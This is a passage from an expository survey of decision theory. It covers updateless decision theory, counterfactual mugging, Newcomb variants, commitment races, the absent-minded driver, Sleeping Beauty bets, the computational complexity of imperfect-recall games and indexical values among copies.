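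Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying is a certain loss of $100. A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem can at least expect to find a million dollars in the box, but someone who pays Omega knows that she will get nothing back. Before the toss, she would have gained in expectation by signing a contract that fined her $1,000 for refusing, but she hears about the deal only after the coin has landed.

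Demski and Garrabrant show that such cases don't need a supernatural predictor, because keeping an ordinary secret can have the same structure. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants p to be small. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High, so he does best to state his true probability.

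Alice plays once and draws a Low card. Showing it seems obviously right, because Bob then states 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob is good at working out how Alice reasons, so if she would show a Low card, he will infer that a hidden card is High.

| | Loss with a Low card | Loss with a High card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show Low cards | 0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

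If she never shows a card, Bob learns nothing and states 1/2, so she loses 25 cents whether the card is High or Low. When the card is Low, she could avoid that loss by showing it. But hiding Low cards would have saved her 75 cents had the card been High, because Bob could not have inferred a High card from her silence. This is counterfactual mugging with a perceptive opponent in place of Omega.

### Choosing the policy first

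Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility, as judged before any observation, and then takes the action that policy assigns to what it has observed. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He treats the agent as a program S and the world as a larger program that runs S, possibly in several places. In his model of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100. The world program runs S if the coin lands on the losing side, and runs Omega's prediction of S if it lands on the other. A policy of paying leaves the agent with either nothing or $10,100, an average of $5,050. A policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way, so the agent pays.

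McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formula for the value of a policy f:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all possible histories E of the world.

Here M(f, E) is the probability of E on the supposition that the agent implements f. The agent finds the best policy, f\*, without looking at its input, and on receiving input X it returns f\*(X). In Dai's first version, the agent chose only an output for the input it received. He later changed this so that the agent chooses the outputs for all inputs together. The change matters if, for example, two copies of the program receive different inputs and win a prize only by giving different answers. Neither version specifies how to calculate M. UDT specifies when to evaluate a policy but still needs a supposition rule, so the problem of what else to treat as different when a program is supposed to return something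 it does not in fact return remains unsolved.

Despite the name, an updateless agent's policy can respond to every observation. In another of Dai's examples, the agent must predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls. The policy with the best average score assigns red a probability of 5/10 at the first draw, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two, the same probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. UDT departs from ordinary updating only when the agent's action after one observation affects the outcome in cases where it observes something else.

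Economists and philosophers had already described two other ways to relate earlier and later choices. A sophisticated agent, in a sense that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz, predicts what it will want later and plans around it. Sophisticated Alice expects that she would show a Low card, so before the draw she would pay up to 25 cents for a locked box to keep the card in. A resolute agent, described by the philosopher Edward McClennen, updates its beliefs but keeps to a plan it adopted earlier. Resolute Alice decides to hide her card and then hides it, without needing a box. In counterfactual mugging, what these agents do depends on when they hear about the deal:

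| | Hears of the deal before the toss | Hears of it after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses afresh each time | refuses | refuses |
| Sophisticated | binds itself to pay if it can, otherwise refuses | refuses |
| Resolute | pays | has no plan to keep, so refuses |
| Updateless | pays | pays |

The right-hand column shows how UDT differs from resoluteness. A resolute agent can justify its choice by pointing to a plan it made earlier. An updateless agent pays even though it never made such a plan, because it would have made one if it had considered the matter before the evidence arrived.

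### Do acts and policies answer different questions?

Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same form as the opened envelope. The small box contains $1,000. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the large box full, would leave the small one. When she sees that the large box is full, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, which is worth $1,000 more than taking only the large one. UDT recommends leaving the small box, because only agents with that policy find the large box full.

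In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that people who take one box here nearly always end up richer, but he holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000. If he is right, the success of a policy is no argument for the acts it prescribes. The philosopher William MacAskill generalizes this position. In what he calls the global version of CDT, an agent can apply causal reasoning to anything she might evaluate, including acts and characters. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Daniel Herrmann takes a similar view of UDT, which he thinks applies EDT's standard to policies instead of acts. On this view, the seller should want to be a person who would accept 320, but she should wait when she reads 320.

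Cole Wyeth divides the subject into three theories, each of which simplifies less than the one before:

- Action theory looks for the best act. It separates the decision-maker from the rest of the world and ignores how she works inside. CDT belongs here, and Wyeth thinks AIXI is arguably its general solution.
- Policy theory looks for the best policy, on the assumption that facts about the policy may leak out and affect the world in other ways than through the agent's acts. Wyeth places FDT here, along with some versions of EDT.
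- Agent theory looks for the best agent to build, when the agent is part of the world and runs on physical hardware. Wyeth knows of no general solution.

He therefore thinks it is a mistake to argue over whether CDT or EDT is better, because they answer different questions. Action theory makes the least realistic assumptions but has produced nearly all the useful results, so he would start from it and correct it where necessary. He also finds policy theory's assumptions odd, because it is unclear why the world should have access to an agent's policy but not to the program that implements it. The difficulty with agent theory is that the best thing to build may not be intelligent, such as a boat when a flood is coming.

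### Putting an agent into a problem

In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues against this division of labour, starting from the definition of a decision problem. An adviser tells someone what to do given her current beliefs and options, which Demski calls a decision-point, and never has to ask how she got there. Someone designing an agent needs to know more than the decision-point. Demski defines a decision procedure as a function from decision-points to actions. A decision problem is then a function, possibly involving chance, that takes in a decision procedure and returns a world (a record of what happened) and a utility. To produce the world, the problem may run the procedure at any number of decision-points, including hypothetical ones, but may not read its source code.

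This lets us check whether a procedure fits a problem by running the procedure in the problem and seeing whether the beliefs it receives are true of the resulting worlds. When they are, Demski calls the problem calibrated for that procedure. He defines this precisely in two ways. Under observation calibration, the problem supplies an observation, such as "the large box is full", each time it runs the procedure, and the agent's probabilities must match the actual frequencies in worlds where that observation is true. If there are no such worlds, this requirement doesn't apply. Under subjective-state calibration, the agent's probabilities must match the actual frequencies in the runs where the agent has those beliefs, even if it has them only inside a predictor's calculation.

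Transparent Newcomb passes the test of observation calibration for every procedure. Omega asks the procedure what it would do on seeing a full box. If the answer is "take both", Omega leaves the box empty, so the agent never sees it full and there is no frequency that its beliefs could fail to match. The smoking lesion fails the test for CDT, because a procedure that follows CDT smokes whether or not it has the lesion. Its smoking is therefore not evidence of the lesion, and the statistics it was told are false for it. Demski concludes that critics can't fairly hold CDT's performance on the smoking lesion against it. He generally counts it in a procedure's favour that a troublesome problem cannot arise for it, though he allows for exceptions.

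David Lewis had rejected restrictions of this kind. He accepted that a fully rational agent who knows herself will never face a Newcomb problem, but thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Demski replies that an adviser may want to help such people, but nobody deliberately designs a flawed agent. He admits that calibration is unrealistic, because agents can be badly mistaken about their circumstances, and thinks guarantees about what agents can learn should eventually replace calibration.

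If observation calibration is the right test and an agent's average utility is the right score, UDT does best in transparent Newcomb and in counterfactual mugging. There is then only one question, and an act that spoils a good policy is a worse answer to it. But transparent Newcomb fails subjective-state calibration for an agent that would take both boxes, because that agent is certain that the large box is full while Omega leaves it empty. Demski repairs the problem by letting the agent know only that the box appears full. The agent must then allow that it may exist only in Omega's calculation, where its choice would determine what Omega puts in the real box, so an agent that updates can have its own reason to take one box.

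Demski prefers observation calibration because it seems more general. Nearly every problem that passes the test of subjective-state calibration can be redescribed to pass this one, but the reverse seems to require limits on what predictors can do. He also finds it odd that, under subjective-state calibration, Omega can change the problem by imagining an extra scenario and then doing nothing about it. Still, he thinks he might be persuaded that the two tests are equally general. His definition makes the dispute more precise but doesn't settle it, because someone who thinks acts should be judged after the evidence arrives can adopt the test that suits that view.

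### One agent or several?

Demski's other argument does not depend on which test is right. An agent found in nature is a collection of parts and decisions that serve shared purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through water, and its heart doesn't work against its skin. He infers that good advice should not set one agent's decision-points against one another. If Alice follows the advice to show a Low card, she saves 25 cents but costs the Alice who might have drawn a High card 75 cents.

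The principle is easiest to accept in a symmetric version of counterfactual mugging. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900 either way, while one that always refuses gains nothing. A CDT agent still refuses in both cases, because its payment now has no effect on a prediction about the other case. An EDT agent may pay, if it takes its own payment as evidence of what it would have done in the other case.

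The original mugging is harder because only the agent who sees heads gains from a policy of paying, while the agent who sees tails loses. If avoiding conflict means only that no other policy would be better for some decision-points and worse for none, then refusing to pay meets the condition, since any change would hurt the agent who sees tails. Demski accepts this. He suggests, in a proposal he has not fully worked out, that agents may be uncertain about what they care about as well as about the facts. An agent that cares only about the actual world can learn from the toss which world matters, and refuse to pay. An agent that treats every fact this way is fully updateful, and one that treats no facts this way is fully updateless. This position seems sensible, but it concedes much of what MacAskill and Herrmann wanted, because whether to pay Omega now depends on what the agent values.

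### The bomb

MacAskill's best-known case against evaluating choices in advance involves two open boxes, Left and Right, one of which you must take. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there if he predicted that you would take Right on seeing it, and left the box empty if he predicted that you would take Left. He was wrong only once in every trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. You can see the bomb. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever respond to what you do.

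Someone whose policy is to take Right will almost certainly lose $100, while someone whose policy is to take Left will almost certainly find it empty and lose nothing, but has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death. Left is the better policy when judged in advance, unless death is worse than losing $10²⁶. UDT and FDT therefore recommend taking Left even when the agent can see the bomb there. MacAskill and many others regard this recommendation as a refutation.

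Defenders reply that people accept far greater risks of death for much less than $100, and that nearly everyone with this policy keeps the $100. They cannot also argue that the situation never arises, because the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. A few people who would take Left do see a bomb, and they are right to believe it is there, so Bomb passes Demski's test of observation calibration. The two sides still disagree about whether an agent should give any weight to cases it now knows it is not in.

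The same reasoning is more attractive in a case of blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer loses something by making a threat, so he threatens only people he expects to pay. He will leave alone anyone whose policy is to refuse. But if he threatens such a person by mistake, she has to refuse and let him publish her secret, because otherwise she never had that policy. Almost everyone agrees that she should bind herself to refuse if she gets the chance beforehand. One could keep all of UDT's advice and describe following it as loyalty to an earlier self instead of as rational choice. That would make Bomb less shocking, though it is an odd kind of loyalty if the earlier self never considered the question.

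### A prior that has to foresee everything

An updateless agent also depends heavily on its prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything. Under Demski's definition, a decision problem gives the procedure its present beliefs but not its prior, so UDT's advice can't be calculated from the decision-point alone. Each problem that passes the test of observation calibration has an optimal procedure, but no single procedure is optimal for all of them. CDT and EDT do well in fewer problems, but EDT needs only the decision-point, and CDT needs only the decision-point and causal information.

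To show how much the prior matters, a reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose that, before meeting either of them, you think you will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent who then meets Omega cannot use that fact to dismiss No-mega, because doing so would be updating.

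In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski develops this into an objection to the theory he otherwise favours. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to ending up on Earth and 50% to ending up in Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake and reward visitors whose policy on Earth is to update. If the reward is worth more than the $4,950 from Omega's deal, the agent will refuse to pay Omega, however much evidence it gathers that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards. To learn about an unfamiliar world, an agent needs a broad prior, which will include many worlds like Lizard World. An updateless agent with such a prior may therefore never learn to act well in the world it is in.

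In another of his cases, Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week instead. The calculation never changes, so if the deal was good in the first week, an updateless agent keeps paying forever. Many people who would pay once will feel at some point that they are wasting money on a world that never existed.

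Demski considers requiring agents to learn eventually. At any time, the agent would choose its policy using the beliefs it had at some earlier time, and that earlier time would move forward without limit. It would pay Omega for a while and later stop. One objection is that the agent will sometimes abandon plans it now thinks good, so it has a reason to modify itself to prevent this. Demski answers that this assumes the agent is right to trust its prior. He gives the example of an AI whose designers have narrowed their own prior to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster, and expect the AI to find out which is correct. They would want it to update on that question. He also notes that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would choose to stay as it is. He has not found a general rule for when to update, and offers the requirement mainly to show that UDT and learning can conflict.

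Embedded agents pose a more basic difficulty for UDT, which makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation it might face, as Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge. The seller who had never thought of having no buyer had no policy for that case and couldn't have compared policies that mention it. An agent smaller than its world will keep thinking of new possibilities, so its earlier self doesn't know enough to make all its decisions.

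### Committing before thinking

When several agents choose policies in advance, each may want to be the first to commit. *Another attempt to explain UDT* gives an example it calls the stupid winner paradox. Two players each demand a share of $10, and both get nothing if their demands total more than $10. Two superintelligences would presumably agree to take $5 each. But a human playing against a superintelligence can demand $9. The superintelligence predicts this, and its best response is to demand $1. The human wins because she cannot predict the superintelligence's demand and so cannot adapt to it.

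Each player would therefore like to commit to demanding $9 before thinking about the other, but if both do so, both get nothing. This is a commitment race, in which each party gains by committing first but all may lose if they commit in ignorance. Because a prediction can be as effective as an announcement, the order in which the parties work things out, which researchers call logical time, matters more than ordinary time. An updateless agent can choose its policy as if it did not yet know the opponent's demand, which seems to help in such a race, but there is no obvious point at which it should stop thinking and choose. It may commit to something disastrous if it chooses too early, but if it waits until it understands its opponent, giving in may be its only sensible option.

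More computing power can also be a disadvantage against a predictor. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is powerful enough to simulate Omega. The agent learns Omega's prediction this way and then takes both boxes, whatever the prediction was. Omega can foresee this without simulating the agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

Kosoy argues that no theory could remove this kind of disadvantage completely. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. A driver who follows any sensible theory will swerve for a rock, which never swerves. Two drivers who both follow that theory must reach a symmetric result, such as tossing a shared coin to decide who swerves. A rock therefore does better against such a driver than she does against a copy of herself. This shows that we cannot expect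 a good theory to beat every opponent, but it leaves open how an agent should decide which commitments to make and which to resist.

### Wei Dai's list

Wei Dai has since suggested that the main result of thinking about UDT may be to show that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. Where philosophers saw one large open problem, the choice between EDT and CDT, he lists seven:

- Many people have values that refer to themselves, such as wanting to survive. UDT requires a utility function that stays the same whatever the agent learns about who it is, so it assumes such values away.
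- Commitment races extend into logical time, and the obvious way to make an agent updateless about logical facts may not work.
- UDT treats different ways of reasoning about one's place in the world as different preferences, but doesn't explain where those preferences come from.
- Agents that follow CDT can do better than updateless agents when they are a hidden minority.
- Game theory is more confusing for updateless agents than for those that follow CDT.
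- UDT assumes that an agent can read its own source code. People can't, so it is unclear how they should judge which other decisions are linked to theirs.
- Nobody has found a satisfactory way to define what would follow if a program returned something different, or shown that such a definition leads to reasonable decisions.

In the hidden-minority problem, a tenth of a population follows CDT and the rest follow UDT, nobody can tell who is who, and random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are the same as in the proof-searching agent's game against its twin: 3 for defecting alone, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating alone. The UDT players cooperate because that gives them an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, whereas they would get only 1 if they all defected. The CDT players defect and average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Dai takes this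 seriously because people often defend UDT by claiming that other agents would want to adopt it, and the CDT players have good reason not to. One reply is that it always helps to be mistaken for a cooperator, just as it helps to cheat when nobody can find out. This explains why the CDT players do better, but it doesn't give them a reason to switch to UDT.

Dai knows of no definitive solution to any of the seven and considers most of them wide open. He is no longer sure that UDT is on the right track. Kosoy is more optimistic and thinks all seven reduce to two tasks within her own theory. One is to deal with a principle that seems to rule out experiences worse than not existing. The other is to complete a model of bargaining in which each agent first tries for its best possible result, then gradually lowers its demands. She expects identical agents of this kind to end up cooperating in a three-player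 prisoner's dilemma. But while explaining the model, she found that some of her earlier claims were wrong and that agents that lower their demands at very different speeds may all defect.

The prior again matters a lot, because it affects how quickly an agent lowers its demands. Dai would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary. Kosoy thinks the choice is subjective and that no prior is best in every situation, so she doesn't regard this as a gap in the theory.

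## How should an agent choose when it cannot tell which moment or copy it is?

In Demski's repaired version of the transparent boxes, the agent can't tell whether it is standing in front of real boxes or exists only in Omega's calculation. If Omega runs the calculation and then presents the boxes, both situations occur in the same world. So, unlike an agent unsure whether house prices will rise, this agent could know the world's entire history and still not know which situation it is in. Philosophers call the probabilities an agent assigns to its own place in the world self-locating. A lottery over worlds doesn't settle how to divide a world's probability among situations that look the same to the agent, or whether an agent that supposes it acts differently in one of them should suppose the same about the others.

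### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home on the highway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another, so he can't plan to act differently at the two.

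If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by leaving the choice to chance at each intersection. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Now suppose he has adopted this plan and reaches an intersection. Every trip includes the first intersection and two thirds of trips include the second, so in the long run three out of five arrivals are at the first. He therefore gives the first a probability of 0.6. A plan of continuing with probability p is worth 4p − 3p² from the first intersection and 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p from the second, so its expected value now seems to be

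0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. He apparently has a reason to change his mind, although his preferences are the same and he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection. Yet if he continues with probability 1/3 on every trip, he averages only 1. The new plan also changes the belief it was based on. If he continues only a third of the time, he should give the first intersection a probability of 3/4, and the same calculation then gives p = 1/2. Only at p = 4/9 does the calculation return the plan he started with, and that plan averages about 1.19.

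Piccione and Rubinstein note that "being at the second intersection" would not qualify as a state in Savage's theory, because whether the driver gets there depends on what he does. One response is to exclude such cases, as *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) does with a framework in which no course of events can pass twice through the same information set (a group of situations the agent can't tell apart). But the paper accepts that the driver's story is not self-contradictory, and an agent that others can copy or simulate may face a situation like his.

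### Two beliefs and two suppositions

The calculation at the intersection relies on a rule for self-locating probability and on a supposition rule. There are two main candidates for the first:

- Thirding makes the probability of each situation proportional to the expected number of times the agent will be in it. This gives the driver's 0.6.
- Halving keeps the original probability of each complete history, after excluding histories in which the agent is never in such a situation, and divides it equally among the visits in that history. A driver with the 2/3 plan leaves at the first exit with probability 1/3 and passes through both intersections with probability 2/3. Halving therefore gives the first intersection a probability of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

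The supposition rules are EDT and CDT. Under EDT, the driver treats his choice now as evidence that he makes the same choice at the other intersection, so he supposes that p changes at both. Under CDT, he supposes that he acts differently only at this intersection and keeps to his plan at the other.

The naive calculation gave too much weight to long trips because it combined thirding with EDT. A trip through both intersections counts twice, once for each visit, and on each visit the driver includes the effects of both choices.

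CDT with thirding avoids this. Exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing from the first intersection is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 if he follows his plan at the second, so continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 overall. Since the two options are equal, he has no reason to depart from his plan. EDT with halving also supports the plan, because every history keeps its original probability and so the value of p is again 4p − 3p².

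| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | keep to 2/3 | switch to 1/3 |
| Halving | always continue | keep to 2/3 |

These agreements extend beyond the driver's payoffs. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) restates a chain of results by Oesterheld and Conitzer about when a plan is stable, meaning that the agent never sees a reason to depart from it while carrying it out. Any plan that is best in advance is stable under EDT with halving, and any plan stable under EDT with halving is also stable under CDT with thirding.

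The driver's case shows why CDT fits with thirding. If his plan is to continue with probability p, he expects to make 1 + p visits, and under CDT with thirding, continuing is worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than exiting. Multiplying by the expected number of visits gives 4 − 6p, the slope of the plan's expected payoff, 4p − 3p². The two match because a small change in the plan slightly changes every visit, so its total effect is the sum of the effects of changing one visit at a time. In general, a plan is stable under CDT with thirding exactly when no small shift towards any action would improve it, to a first approximation.

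Neither result holds in reverse, so a stable plan may be a bad one. Suppose a highway has three intersections that look alike, and leaving at the third is worth 6 while every other outcome is worth 0. A driver who continues with probability c at each intersection has an expected payoff of 6c²(1 − c), which is at most 8/9. Always exiting is worth 0, but it is stable under CDT with thirding because continuing just once would not get him to the third intersection. Under EDT with halving, he would change his plan because tossing a coin at every intersection is worth 0.75.

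EDT with halving can fail to choose the best plan when the agent can tell its situations apart. Suppose an agent chooses left or right in each of two such situations, but forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times, and 0 otherwise. Choosing left twice is stable, because changing either choice alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. Agreement with the best plan therefore means only that the agent can carry out that plan without regret, and doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it.

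### Bets in Sleeping Beauty

The names "thirding" and "halving" come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of the first awakening. She knows all this. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

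Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Halfers answer 1/2, because she was certain on Sunday that she would wake and seems to have learned nothing since. They add that if she could foresee assigning heads a probability of 1/3 on Monday, she should already do so on Sunday, but on Sunday the right probability for a fair coin is 1/2.

Bets can test these answers. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if the coin landed heads. If she always buys, she buys one ticket after heads and two after tails. At $4 a ticket, she gains $6 or loses $8, an average loss of $1. At $3, she gains $7 or loses $6, an average gain of 50 cents.

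| | $3 ticket (good in advance) | $4 ticket (bad in advance) |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, thirding | buys | refuses |
| CDT, halving | buys | buys |
| EDT, thirding | refuses | refuses |
| EDT, halving | buys | refuses |

A halfer who follows CDT thinks the $4 ticket is worth $5 and overlooks the second ticket she will buy after tails. A thirder who follows EDT accounts for the second ticket but has already given tails extra weight, so she rejects a good bet. The same two combinations also led the absent-minded driver to choose badly. In 1997, Piccione and Rubinstein used a similar bet to show that a halfer can agree to a series of deals that loses money on average.

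Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* generalises part of this. If the payouts from separate awakenings add up, a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her expected total, while a halfer who follows CDT sometimes does not. This supports thirding for someone who already accepts CDT. But a halfer who follows EDT also always maximises her expected total, so the bets rule out some combinations of credence and decision theory without settling what Beauty should believe.

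The test also assumes that Beauty wants the largest total winnings. If she cared about her average winnings per awakening, tails would cost her $4 instead of $8, and she should buy at any price below $5. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* describes a way to make decisions without assigning self-locating probabilities, and concludes that what agents should do in such cases depends on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards one another.

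### Predictions as copies

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure whether she is real or the simulation. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. One-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she is the simulation, and costs her $1,000 if she is real, so even under CDT it is better by $499,500 in expectation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine how far this approach can justify the ex ante optimal policy under CDT in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

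We can model a predictor who is right 75% of the time as one who tosses a coin, fills the box at random after heads, and simulates the agent after tails. Under thirding, the agent is equally likely to be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation. One-boxing has a higher expected payoff by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667.

Cooper and colleagues' harder example is a variant of the twin prisoner's dilemma in which one twin, Theodora, decides twice without remembering the first time. If the other twin, Dorothea, cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would cooperate with this probability if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Her two decisions would then involve six simulated Dorotheas, so under thirding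 Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated. Three policies are stable under CDT: always defecting, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. The last is the best of all possible policies, and the second is the worst. As with the three intersections, CDT allows the best policy but also allows worse ones.

The method works whenever the other party's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy. It can fail if that behaviour jumps, as when a predictor reads the agent's source code and fills the box only if the agent's probability of one-boxing is at least 1/2. Cooper and colleagues show that for some jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT compatible with the best policy. The method also needs the agent to wonder whether she is the prediction, and a causal decision theorist may refuse to do so if the predictor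 doesn't run simulations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act as she does, but someone who thinks a prediction is just a record of what she will do has no reason to think she might be one.

### How hard is it to find a good plan?

The driver's plan was worth 4p − 3p², and the value of a plan is always a polynomial in the probabilities it gives to actions. Tewolde and colleagues prove that any such polynomial also gives the value of plans in some problem of imperfect recall, where the agent forgets things it knew. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximising a polynomial.

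One of their proofs uses 3-SAT to show how hard it is to find the best plan. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether each variable on a list can be set to true or false so that every clause on another list, such as "x or y or not z", is true. In the corresponding decision problem, chance picks a clause, and the agent sets the clause's three variables one at a time, seeing only the current variable's name and forgetting its earlier settings. The agent gets 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. A plan worth 1 exists exactly when all the clauses can be true together. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a method that always found the best plan in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size) would prove that P = NP.

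Settling for a stable plan can make the task easier. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects the results. The stable plans in the table are those under EDT with halving and CDT with thirding. Precision is moderate if the running time may grow as some power of 1/error, and high if it may grow only with the number of correct digits.

| Goal | Result | What the hardness assumes |
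|---|---|---|
| Decide whether some plan reaches a given value, within a small fixed error | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Find a plan stable under EDT, moderate precision | no polynomial-time method in general, but one exists if the number of actions per situation is bounded | NP ≠ ZPP |
| Find a plan stable under CDT, moderate precision | polynomial time | nothing |
| Find a plan stable under CDT, high precision | CLS-complete | some CLS problems have no polynomial-time method |

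ZPP contains the problems that a randomised method can solve without error in polynomial time on average. CLS contains problems that can be solved by repeatedly making small improvements, though this may take very many steps. All the assumptions in the last column are still open.

A game with several players may have no equilibrium when a player forgets her earlier choices. In one example, a footballer taking a penalty chooses a side before the whistle, forgets it, and chooses again before kicking. She can score only if the choices match. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will dive that way, but if she picks at random both times, her choices often differ and she would do better to settle on one side. Deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder.

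Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested algorithms on 61 problems, including some in which an AI system can't tell whether it is being tested in a simulation. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, failed on all but tiny problems. Regret matching was the fastest at finding plans stable under CDT. It favours actions in proportion to how much better they would have done so far. It was often orders of magnitude faster than the usual method, gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a plan in the direction that improves it fastest, and the plans it found were at least as good. This is encouraging for agents that need a workable plan, but regret matching doesn't guarantee that the plan will be good.

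### Copies that each care about "me"

In the cases so far, all the copies or moments of an agent have wanted the same thing. But many people's values refer to the person who holds them, so copies of such a person can disagree even when each knows exactly which one it is.

Suppose a machine will copy Ana tonight. One copy will wake in a red room and the other in a blue room. A button in the red room pays the copy there $10 and costs the copy in the blue room $30. Tonight Ana cares only about herself, and she thinks she is equally likely to wake in either room. Pressing the button is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −$10 to her, so she hopes nobody presses it. Tomorrow the copy in the red room will also care only about herself, and she will press it to gain $10.

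Wei Dai calls such values indexical because, like the word "I," they refer to different things for different agents. He objects that they are not stable under reflection. If Ana could rewrite her values tonight, she would make each copy care about both equally. Updateless choice assumes that agents have no indexical values, so someone would have to replace hers before applying the theory to her decision.

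One could reply, correctly, that other values are also unstable if the agent updates on evidence. Before Omega tosses the coin, someone who cares only about the total amount of money in the world would want to be a person who pays, yet they would refuse after seeing tails. But an updateless agent can avoid that instability without changing what it values, whereas Ana can't.

Vanessa Kosoy compares the disagreement between copies to the conflict between a person who wants to save today and her self next week, who wants to spend. She thinks it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and irrational not to. The agents in her own theory can care about their own experiences, but they value all their copies equally. She thinks rational copies should be able to negotiate a single set of values. However, they seem to need to do this before they learn which copy they are,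 because once the copy in the red room knows where she is, the copy in the blue room has nothing to offer her. Even a commitment made tonight would protect only copies made from now on. If someone had secretly copied Ana yesterday, tonight's Ana would have no selfish reason to include that copy.

### Weighting copies by how easy they are to describe

An agent that gives up the word "me" must decide how much each copy counts. The obvious choice, equal weights, doesn't work if there are infinitely many copies, or if it is unclear whether a computer with thick wires is running one copy or two. In the late 1990s Wei Dai suggested weighting each copy by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its experiences, though he has since rejected the idea. People usually assume that such a program first simulates a world and then picks out the copy's location in it. Each extra binary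 digit in the program halves the weight, so a copy whose location takes ten more digits to describe counts 1/1024 as much. The weights add up to a finite total even if there are infinitely many copies.

A drawback is that copies with identical experiences can count very differently. If the red room takes three fewer binary digits to describe than the blue one, the copy there has eight times the weight. Pressing the button is then worth 8/9 × 10 − 1/9 × 30, or about $5.56, so tonight's Ana would approve of it only because one room has a shorter description. The lengths also depend on the programming language, and no language is privileged. It is also unclear whether the shortest program would divide neatly into a world and a location. Even with a fixed language, no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program, so anyone using these weights has to guess them.

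## How can an agent choose well when thinking is costly and mathematics is uncertain?

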